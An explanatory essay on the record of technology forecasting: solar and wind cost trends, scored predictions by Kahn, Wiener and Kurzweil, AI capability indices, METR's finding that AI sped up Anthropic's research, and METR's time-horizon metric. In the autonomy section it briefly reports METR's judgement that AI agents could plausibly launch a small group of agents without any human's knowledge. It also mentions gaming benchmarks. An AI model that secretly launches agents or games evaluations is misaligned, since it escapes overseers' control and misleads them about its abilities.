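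If these trends continue, solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, in 2020 dollars. Wind will cost about $43 and will still be falling toward a floor of about $35. Wind has a floor because only part of its cost is shrinking. Suppose that turbines make up half of a $100 cost and get 4% cheaper a year, while the other half stays the same. The total falls by 2% a year at first, and extrapolating that rate for fifty years gives about $37. The actual total would be about $57, including the $50 that stayed the same.

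The solar forecast has the same weakness within its "everything else" category, which includes wiring, labour and permits. If one of these stops getting cheaper, it will eventually make up most of the cost, and the overall fall will slow. Baumgärtner and Farmer have only one series for the global average of each technology, too few to validate a method, although their forecasts of the latest years, made without data from those years, were consistent with what happened. The solar figure also leaves out the cost of storing electricity for the night.

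Moore's law and Wright's law should start to give different cost forecasts for solar and wind once their growth slows. That must happen before about 2036, when they would supply all of the world's useful energy if they kept spreading at the current rate. The slowdown makes no difference to costs under Moore's law, but under Wright's law costs would fall more slowly, with solar electricity at $12 to $15 in 2050 in plausible scenarios.

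We can already check one real forecast. Farmer and Lafond's method, using data up to 2013, gives a median price of about 30 cents per watt for solar panels in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the cost that year at 26 cents, and the gap is slightly larger after adjusting for inflation. That is a good result for a ten-year forecast, though solar panels are again a famous success.

Farmer and Lafond did much worse when they extrapolated solar energy use. They noted that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027 if the historical trend continued, but warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. In 2025, all renewables other than hydropower supplied 6%. Even if all of that were solar, its share would have to more than triple in two years to reach 20%.

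Still, extrapolation has beaten professional modellers on solar costs. The computer models of economy and climate behind many international climate reports used to substantially overestimate the future cost of renewables. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 more recent projections from such models, and 85% of the solar projections were still above the median of their forecasts. Most of the difference disappeared once they corrected the models' outdated starting costs, so the modellers' view of the trend was reasonable by then.

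### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

Long-range forecasters usually try to predict which inventions will exist, which is harder than extrapolating a cost curve. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with backgrounds in science and industry to score each prediction on the list. The five possible scores, from best to worst, were: "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the predictions averaged "Okay" or better, the threshold for counting as accurate.

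Averaging the judges' answers makes this figure slightly less reliable. If four judges said "Bingo" and the other four said "Not Yet", the prediction passed, even though half the panel thought it hadn't happened. The judges disagreed most about vague items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which would almost certainly come true in some sense.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same hundred items, so we don't know how hard the predictions were or whether 45% is a good result. But we can compare the result with the forecasters' own confidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, which could mean only that they thought most of the items had a good chance. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which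 they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is a probability of 83%, so they must have put the original hundred higher still. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, and it's hard to interpret those odds any other way.

About 80% of the predictions about computers and communication came true, but no other field did better than 50%. Albright asks whether steady trends such as Moore's law made computing more predictable. That is plausible, since a forecaster who knows that computing will be thousands of times cheaper can safely predict that businesses will use a lot of it. But one of the four best-rated predictions, "pervasive business use of computers", was also very broad, because it gave a direction and a deadline that almost any kind of computer would satisfy.

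The worst-rated predictions were much more specific. Of the bottom four, two were about human hibernation and one was about using nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and generating power. Engineers in 1967 already knew how to set off a nuclear explosion, so at least for excavation, the obstacle was more whether anyone would want or allow it than what the technology could do.

Kahn and Wiener's score is not unusual. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions Americans made in that period and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly, and expertise in the particular subject did not improve it at all. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This counts against forecasts of autonomy and interdependence,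 which depend on what people do with machines as well as on what the machines can do.

Predicting breakthroughs only a few years ahead also seems hard. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judged the breakthrough technologies picked by MIT's magazine *Technology Review* to be poor forecasts. It suggests watching for components that are improving rapidly, such as computer chips, because these can make many other products affordable. Forecasters would then be using extrapolation to narrow down which inventions to take seriously.

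### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's record is more relevant here than most forecasters' because he derives his predictions from exponential trends. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he began studying rates of change after realising that technology businesses often fail because their timing is wrong. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail that others can score many of its predictions.

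Kurzweil counted 78% of his predictions as exactly right. Stuart Armstrong organised independent scorings with volunteers from LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. According to the discussion under *Assessing Kurzweil*, they rated slightly less than a third of the 2009 predictions true, about a third false and the rest somewhere in between.

For 2019, Armstrong divided the text into 105 statements. Each volunteer rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, and 34 people sent in just over 3,000 ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals:

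| Rating | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

The volunteers unanimously rejected five predictions, all of them about virtual reality or remote touch. One was that ordinary phone calls would include three-dimensional images projected through displays in front of the eyes. One of the most successful predictions, made in 1999, was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

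These scores depend heavily on who counts and how. Kurzweil predicted that people would typically have about a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and defended this partly by counting each core of a processor as a separate computer. Most people would say that a phone with an eight-core chip is one computer. The volunteers' method could also be generous. Kurzweil predicted "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteers scored these as two predictions and marked the second correct, though someone who had never heard of intelligent roads could have made it. A single mistake can also be counted many times when several predictions depend on the same technology, as they did with virtual reality.

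The scoring shows that Kurzweil's dates were unreliable twenty years out, and less reliable than they were ten years out. We can't say whether he did better or worse than other informed people, because nobody collected rival predictions in 1999 on the same 105 statements. Many of his statements were bold, and a forecaster can easily score higher by making safe predictions that tell us less.

Kurzweil's defenders reply that he is right about what will happen but wrong about when. By 2019 many of his predictions for 2009 looked much better, and speech recognition and machine translation had recently become good enough for everyday use. This defence has two versions, which imply different dates for his 2019 predictions. If he has the rate of progress right but is ten years early, most of them should be true by 2029. If he expects progress to be twice as fast as it is, they should take until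 2039, because twenty years of predicted progress takes forty.

Someone could rescore the list in those years to find out, but the test would have to allow for many of the statements only being able to go from false to true. A prediction that a device will be widely available may be wrong for decades, but once it comes true it counts as correct from then on, so even a poor forecaster's score will rise given enough time. Rescoring also wouldn't make predictions about form correct, such as the book's prediction that computers would by now use three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes.

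### Why the human record is so hard to read

Collecting more old forecasts may not help much. Muehlhauser (2019), *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried this for a philanthropic foundation that wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range plans. The main finding is that we can't learn much from most historical forecasts, even those that cover ten years or more and are past their deadline.

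Many long-range forecasts are too vague to judge. A forecast from 1964 expected automation to advance by 2000 from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". This prediction about technological intelligence has a date, but it's unclear whether a chess computer would count. Other forecasts are precise but give no probability, so when one fails, we can't tell whether it was a bad forecast or a reasonable gamble. There is also rarely a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation made at the same time, to show whether the experts' judgment added anything. The foundation paid Bryce Space and Technology, a consultancy, to score a further set of long-range forecasts, and Muehlhauser found those results hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

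The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts for probabilities on questions with clear answers. But most of the forecasts that had come due when he published his main results in 2005 were for five years or less. Accuracy fell towards chance by the five-year mark, although Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than commonly believed. The questions were also mainly about elections, economic growth, military spending and borders. Few of these follow a trend as steady as the cost of a transistor, so we can't judge how well experts would predict technology from their failure to predict such things five years ahead.

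## Measured trends in machine intelligence

No record of technological intelligence goes back as far as the price of light. The nearest substitute is the cost of computation.

### The cost of computation

Nordhaus, who traced the price of light, did the same for computing in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He again tracked a service, in this case calculation, as the devices providing it changed, starting with people doing sums by hand in the nineteenth century. He found that performance had improved since then by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used.

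Nearly all of that improvement came after progress sped up around the Second World War. In a 2001 draft of the study, Nordhaus estimated that computing became perhaps ten times more efficient in the century before the war, or a doubling about every thirty years. From 1940 to 2001, computing power grew by an average of 55% a year, doubling about every nineteen months. Extending the previous century's trend from 1940 to 2001 would have predicted a fourfold improvement, but the actual improvement was about 400-billion-fold.

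Kurzweil's graph of computing looks smoother, with a doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950. This may be partly because the period includes the first electronic computers, whose sudden gains raise the average for the mechanical decades before them.

Computation is an input to intelligence rather than a measure of it. A calculator that runs a million times faster finishes its sums sooner but still can't translate a letter. What a machine can do with its computing power depends on its software, which has improved at a different rate.

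### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Benchmarks measure intelligence more directly, but each one works only over a narrow range of capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A benchmark that is too hard also fails to distinguish between models. OpenAI's first two GPT language models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although the second was much more capable.

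Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks together using 1,324 scores from 179 models. This is possible because the tests overlap. If an old model and a newer one both took an easy test, and the newer one and the latest both took a hard test, the newer model's two scores connect the old model to the latest. The formula for each score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

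C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. σ is the logistic function, an S-curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer estimates C, D and α by searching for the values that best fit all the scores together. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave a common-sense test called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1.

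On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, a gap of 10 percentage points. On a test whose difficulty equals GPT-5's capability, with the same α, it predicts 26% and 50%, a gap of 24 points. A forecaster who looked only at WinoGrande would therefore underestimate the improvement.

The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The formula contains no dates, so the method did not force the trend to be a straight line. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers work, keeps a rescaled version up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

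### How far to trust the line

Extending the line gives a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. Ho and colleagues call this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Scores could rise more slowly if growth in computing power slows, or faster if AI systems help with AI research.

Ho and colleagues also ran a hindcast from September 2024, a date they chose as a hard case. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared just after that date. The hindcast slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

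The best-fitting trend line with one change in slope puts that change in April 2024, when the rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year. The average rate of 0.55 therefore combines a slower period with a faster one. Over three years, the faster rate would add about 0.4 units more than the average rate. By the study's rough conversion from capability to time horizon, a model with those extra 0.4 units could complete tasks almost five times as long.

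The bend may not be real, since the same procedure found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. Other evidence makes a real bend more likely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 40% acceleration in time horizons in October 2024 and a 90% acceleration in Epoch's own index in April 2024. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, also from Epoch AI, found that separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit best on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

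A deeper objection is that the index's units come from the formula. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 may not represent the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. The post adds that models and benchmarks influence each other, so the 2024 acceleration could be an artefact that both measures share.

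This objection barely weakens a claim about direction. If better models get higher numbers, stretching parts of the scale won't turn progress into decline. But it can turn a steady trend into an accelerating one, so any claim that progress is "twice as fast" depends on the scale used.

### Prediction as a measure

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for measuring progress without benchmarks, by tracking how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. The proposed measure is log-perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. On OpenAI's test text, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and recent models are below 0.8.

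OpenAI may be able to forecast this number, but even a perfect forecast would not tell us which problems the next model could solve. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says nobody could know beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. After an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, OpenAI's system began solving long-standing mathematical problems one after another, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

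Log-perplexity also doesn't capture progress made after pretraining. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Benchmark scores rose greatly in that time, mainly because of reasoning and other later training. Log-perplexity is also hard to compare across companies, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

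### Compute, algorithms and spending

Progress in AI has come from using more computing power, or "compute", and from algorithms that use it better. To separate them, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same recipe at different sizes, so any difference in capability should come from compute:

C = k·ln F + b

F is the number of calculations used in training, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.30 a year. Better algorithms therefore cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no reduction to a fiftyfold one, mostly because k differs between the three families.

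On the central figures, algorithms account for 0.30 of the yearly 0.55 units. The other 0.25 would need compute to grow about 4.4-fold a year. If computation were still getting cheaper at Nordhaus's postwar rate, the same spending would buy about 1.6 times as much compute each year. Developers would have to increase their spending about 2.8-fold a year to make up the rest, which can't go on for long. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $3 trillion in ten years.

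For now, revenue is helping to pay for it. The writer Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it, without either company needing to grow faster. A forecaster who extrapolated that acceleration would be wrong once Anthropic made up most of the total.

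Compute and algorithms are hard to separate completely, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that improve algorithms. The estimate also depends on the choice of models. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, the compute needed fell about ninefold a year, with estimates ranging from threefold to fortyfold.

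One well-known forecast shows how much the pace of algorithmic progress matters. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. It projected the growth of compute and the improvement of algorithms, and used five guesses for how much compute training would need, including one based on the computing capacity of the human brain. Its central date was in the early 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the premises have held up impressively but the date now looks about twenty years too late. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that it halves in less than five months.

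### METR's investigation of Anthropic

All of these drivers involve human researchers, who design the algorithms and decide how to use the compute. If AI takes over some of that work, progress in AI will contribute to further progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026 looking for signs of this. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

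Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio was 1.4 when models from every developer were included. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than theirs.

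According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the philosopher Toby Ord reached 1.4 by a different method. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. A jump followed by growth at the old rate can look like faster growth if only a few data points come after it. Anthropic calculated that Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend line, or about five months ahead of it, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above it.

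That explanation works less well now that there are more models. Mowshowitz notes that a one-off jump plausibly explains the public models alone, but not once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

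METR's best guess is that AI's help with research causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be only about 1.2 times as fast without that help. The acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which fits this estimate. But METR thinks other causes played a large part at first, and it cannot publish most of its reasoning. OpenAI reports a steep acceleration in its own pretraining in 2026, which it attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

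Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of AI's help. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls, employees said the latest model let them work up to twelve times faster. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. The answers can also be compatible with a much smaller effect on the company. If AI makes half of the work twelve times faster and doesn't speed up the other half, the whole job gets only about 1.8 times faster.

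METR's conclusion is hard to check mainly because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR accepts that the public must rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that disclosing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The reason is understandable, but outsiders can test the benchmark trend much better than they can test the claim about its cause.

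METR also lists reasons the estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may be slower. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show this, with AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and some growth rates had risen further shortly before the report.

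The exact number matters because Anthropic had promised additional precautions once AI doubled the pace of its research progress. In August it reported a speedup of less than twofold. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic has since said in a stock market filing that it has crossed its threshold. The uncertainty ranged from 1.3 to 3, so nobody could have dated the crossing precisely from the trend.

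### What feedback does to a fitted line

Extending a straight line fitted to past data gives a reliable forecast only if whatever produced the old rate keeps producing it. Feedback changes the rate. Suppose AI capability rises by one unit a year for three years, then by two units in the fourth because AI has begun to help with AI development. A line from the first point to the last has a slope of 1.25, so the forecast rise for the fifth year is 1.25 units. That is too low even if the feedback gets no stronger, because capability keeps rising by two units a year.

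If the feedback does strengthen, the pattern of growth depends on how it strengthens. Suppose that every two units of progress raise the speed by one unit a year, from two to three to four. The fifth year then brings about 3.3 units, and growth keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite. 80,000 Hours describes another possibility, in which every two units of progress double the speed. The first two units then take a year, the next two take six months, the next two take three months, and so on. The total time never exceeds two years, however many steps are added. This is hyperbolic growth, and the formula reaches infinity at the end of the fifth year.

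These histories are all identical through the end of the fourth year, so the data can show that progress has sped up but not whether it will settle at the new rate or keep accelerating. The errors of a straight-line forecast would also all be in the same direction, whereas the random-walk formula used for technology costs assumes that good and bad surprises are equally likely.

Something must eventually limit the process. Useful ideas may become harder to find, or researchers may run short of compute for experiments, however quickly AI can write the code. METR found no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress within twelve months, but it is not confident in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

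### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Eighteen months of AI forecasts provide a small test of how well people predict an accelerating trend. Todd (2026) scored them, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

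| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
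| AI solves a major open mathematical problem | about 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecast that FrontierMath scores would reach 97% in 2030 was more than three years too late. The median forecast for mathematics in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers was about 28 years too late.

Most of these forecasters would have done better by simply extrapolating, provided they used the right stretch of data. In early 2025 they could extrapolate either the long-run trend or the faster one that had begun in 2024. Todd often forecast a point halfway between the two, and the faster trend held. Hedging was reasonable with so little data, especially since the test for acceleration often gives false positives, but it explains only a small part of the error. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, a forecaster who assumed a rate halfway between 0.35 and 0.69 units a year would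 be about four months behind the faster trend after eighteen months.

A second mistake was to extrapolate raw percentages. Todd says he did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. In the logistic formula with α at 1, the first rise takes 0.71 units of capability and the second 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% takes only 0.20. A forecaster who adds two percentage points a year to a low score will therefore predict far too little progress. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

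Neither correction would have been enough to predict the mathematical discoveries. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. Even with a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores, forecasters would still have had to guess the size of that gap.

Building feedback into a forecast can make it too fast. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI speeds up AI research until it produces superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but others can check its many numerical predictions. Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted.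 It had the largest AI company at an annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

These results are weaker evidence about forecasting in general than the number of questions suggests. Faster AI progress than expected raised mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue together, so the errors are closer to one large error than to several independent ones. If progress had been slower over those eighteen months, the cautious forecasts would have looked accurate on most of the same questions. Most forecasters did expect no large effect on output or employment in the wider economy by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

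## Measured trends in machine autonomy

Most of the benchmarks behind these forecasts test whether a system can get an answer right. An employer who wants to hand over a job also needs to know whether the system can finish it without help, and must then decide whether to let it. METR, the nonprofit that investigated Anthropic's research speed, uses a metric called the time horizon to measure systems' capacity to work alone. Nobody has an equally good measure of how much systems are allowed to do alone.

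When an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview set a METR record in spring 2026, the newsletter Faster, Please! argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that the record alone would not persuade American companies to hand work over to AI. Machines may also be able to act without permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small group of agents running without any human's knowledge, but could not have hidden a large group from an active investigation.

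Spending on agents is a rough sign of how much people permit them to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at list prices, 62% more than in September. Extrapolating that growth rate would be unwise, since another year of it would bring the figure to about $780,000 a day. Spending is also a poor measure of permission, because an agent costs as much to run when a person reviews every change as when nobody is watching.

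### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports about four human attempts for a typical task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid times and used an expert's estimate.

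An AI system then tries each task six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the probability that the system completes a task, t is how long the task takes a person, and σ is the same S-curve that Ho and colleagues used for benchmark scores. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is 50%.

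For example, if h is two hours and β is 0.6, the system should complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as about 24 minutes, so requiring higher reliability makes the horizon much shorter.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time.

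The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by the hours a person would need to do them. It is often mistaken for the length of time a system can work unaided, a reading METR explicitly rejects. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a system with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes. It might also work all night on another two-hour task and fail.

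The 50% success rate is also easy to misread, because it is an average across tasks, many of which a system either always completes or always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, a system's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

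### Three doubling times from the same data

METR first estimated in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised its task set, increasing the total from 170 to 228 tasks and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days (95% confidence interval 107 to 161), and since 2024 it was 89 days.

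These rates lead to very different forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the revised tasks. Extrapolating one year from its release gives a horizon of 19 hours with the 196-day doubling time, 37 hours with the 131-day one and 92 hours with the 89-day one.

The choice of tasks also affects the rate. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The revision cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper although the systems had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had measured how long humans take on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

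| System | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

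The top four rows use METR's January figures, which predate its March correction of a statistical mistake. The Opus 4.6 figures come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the Mythos Preview figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The intervals widen because METR can only locate a horizon if the system fails at enough tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Scarce data was already a problem in 2025, when the best systems had horizons of one to four hours and only 14 of the original tasks were in that range. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the topics of those 14 tasks were public, so a company could improve its score by training on similar problems, even by accident.

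Ajeya Cotra, whose *Biological Anchors* report had assumed slow progress in algorithms, now works at METR and has forecast the horizon directly. In January 2026, Cotra expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised the forecast to over 100 hours, if the horizon could still be measured.

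METR published a longer and more open-ended set of tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which is close to the 37 hours that the 131-day doubling time predicts, well above Cotra's January forecast and well below the March one. The match is less close than it looks because the tasks changed again, but a forecaster who used the trend since 2023 would have done well.

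### A test of the logistic curve

METR did not fit a logistic curve to its horizons, partly because early data are a poor guide to such a curve's ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

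Much of that advantage comes from measuring errors in minutes. If a curve predicts a horizon of ten minutes for GPT-4 when the measured value is five, it is wrong by a factor of two, while a prediction of 178 minutes for a later model measured at 173 is only 3% out. Ge and colleagues' comparison counts these five-minute errors equally. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where the GPT-4 error is far larger. The logistic curve had an advantage on the few models with the longest horizons, which dominate a score measured in minutes, and it had an extra parameter to adjust. Ge and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't fair for these reasons.

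They don't state a ceiling, but it must be twice the height of their curve at the inflection point. The best horizons around June 2025 were a little under two hours on the tasks they used, so the ceiling is around three and a half hours.

Time horizons did not level off where the curve implied they would. Opus 4.5 came out days after the last model used to fit the curve, and METR estimated its horizon at 4.8 hours on the same tasks. That estimate alone is weak evidence, because its uncertainty interval started below two hours. METR scored later models only on its revised tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the curve's ceiling by the same percentage puts it at about 5.5 hours. Opus 4.6's central estimate is twice that, although its interval just includes 5.5 hours. The interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, above the adjusted ceiling.

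The same results also count against METR's original exponential, because growth was faster than either curve predicted. Starting from just under three hours in November 2025, a doubling every 196 days gives only about five hours in May 2026, when METR published the result for Mythos Preview.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by its skill at reasoning, each of which follows its own logistic curve. They proved that the product of several such curves with different starting times grows roughly exponentially until the last curve passes its inflection point, then levels off. This pattern resembles Kurzweil's chain of S-curves. From the fitted model, they estimated that basic ability had passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026.

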